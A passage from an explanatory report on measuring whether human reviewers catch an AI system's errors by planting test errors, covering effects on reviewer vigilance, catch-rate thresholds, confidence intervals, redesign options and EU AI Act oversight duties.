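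Planting errors also raises the error rate that reviewers see. If a reviewer sees 20 planted errors over ten working days, alongside 500 real cases that contain five errors, the rate rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Reviewers who notice this have good reason to become more suspicious. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who considers accepting a wrong answer as harmful as rejecting a right one should reject an answer only when the evidence against it outweighs the odds that it is right. Those odds are 99 to 1 in ordinary work but about 20 to 1 during this test, so the reviewer should catch more errors but also overturn more right answers. Spreading the planted errors over 40 working days would raise the overall error rate to only about 2%.

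The simplest solution is to keep planting errors indefinitely, at a low rate. Any extra vigilance then becomes part of the job, and the measured catch rate reflects normal working conditions. An organisation that plans to stop after the test cannot assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

The organisation can measure the effect of planting errors by randomly assigning different rates of them to different teams. It can also have people judge a random sample of real cases from scratch to find the AI's real errors, then compare how many of those and of the planted errors the reviewers caught. This comparison needs a large sample, because at a 1% error rate, 500 cases would contain only about five real errors.

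Planted errors can also cause the loss of trust that Bainbridge warned about. Telling reviewers promptly which errors were planted should limit this, because they can then judge the AI by its real mistakes. But reviewers who expect odd cases to be planted might also take them less seriously, so staff need to treat every error as real until told otherwise.

### When to redesign or remove the review

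The organisation should decide before the test what result would justify keeping the review. Suppose a reviewer handles 12,500 cases a year, the AI makes 125 errors, and the reviewer wrongly overturns 50 right answers. If all mistakes matter equally, the reviewer has to catch more than 50 of the 125 errors, or 40%, to improve accuracy. Catching 60% would produce 25 more right decisions a year than the AI alone, and the organisation would still have to decide whether that was worth the reviewer's salary.

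With 20 planted errors, catching 13 or more would put the whole 95% confidence interval for the catch rate above 40%, and catching three or fewer would put it below. Any result in between calls for more testing, including 12 out of 20, even though the estimated catch rate would be 60%.

If the review fails, the organisation can investigate by asking different people of similar skill to judge the missed cases without AI advice. If they are usually right, the advice or the working conditions are probably causing the reviewers' mistakes, and the organisation should redesign the screen or reduce the workload. If they are usually wrong, reviewers may need more training or better information.

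It can also help to ask reviewers about a case they have just decided. Peh and colleagues switch off the AI after candidates submit their work, then ask them what their work contains. A benefits reviewer who cannot remember an unusual payment on a claim they have just approved may have looked at the payslip without taking it in. The EDPS recommends looking for the causes of a failure in the tools, alerts and procedures before blaming the person who missed it.

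The organisation should then test the redesigned review with new planted errors. If the review still fails but the AI's error rate without it is acceptable, the organisation can remove the routine review, record the decisions as automated, and have people check random cases and hear appeals. If the review fails and that error rate is not acceptable, the organisation should stop using the AI for those decisions, because keeping an ineffective reviewer would provide the kind of cover that Green describes.

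The law may prohibit an organisation from removing human review. Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, the provider of a high-risk system will have to make effective human oversight possible, and the organisation that uses the system will have to assign competent people to oversee it. If the organisation can't make its review work, it should stop using the system, even if the AI is more accurate without a reviewer.
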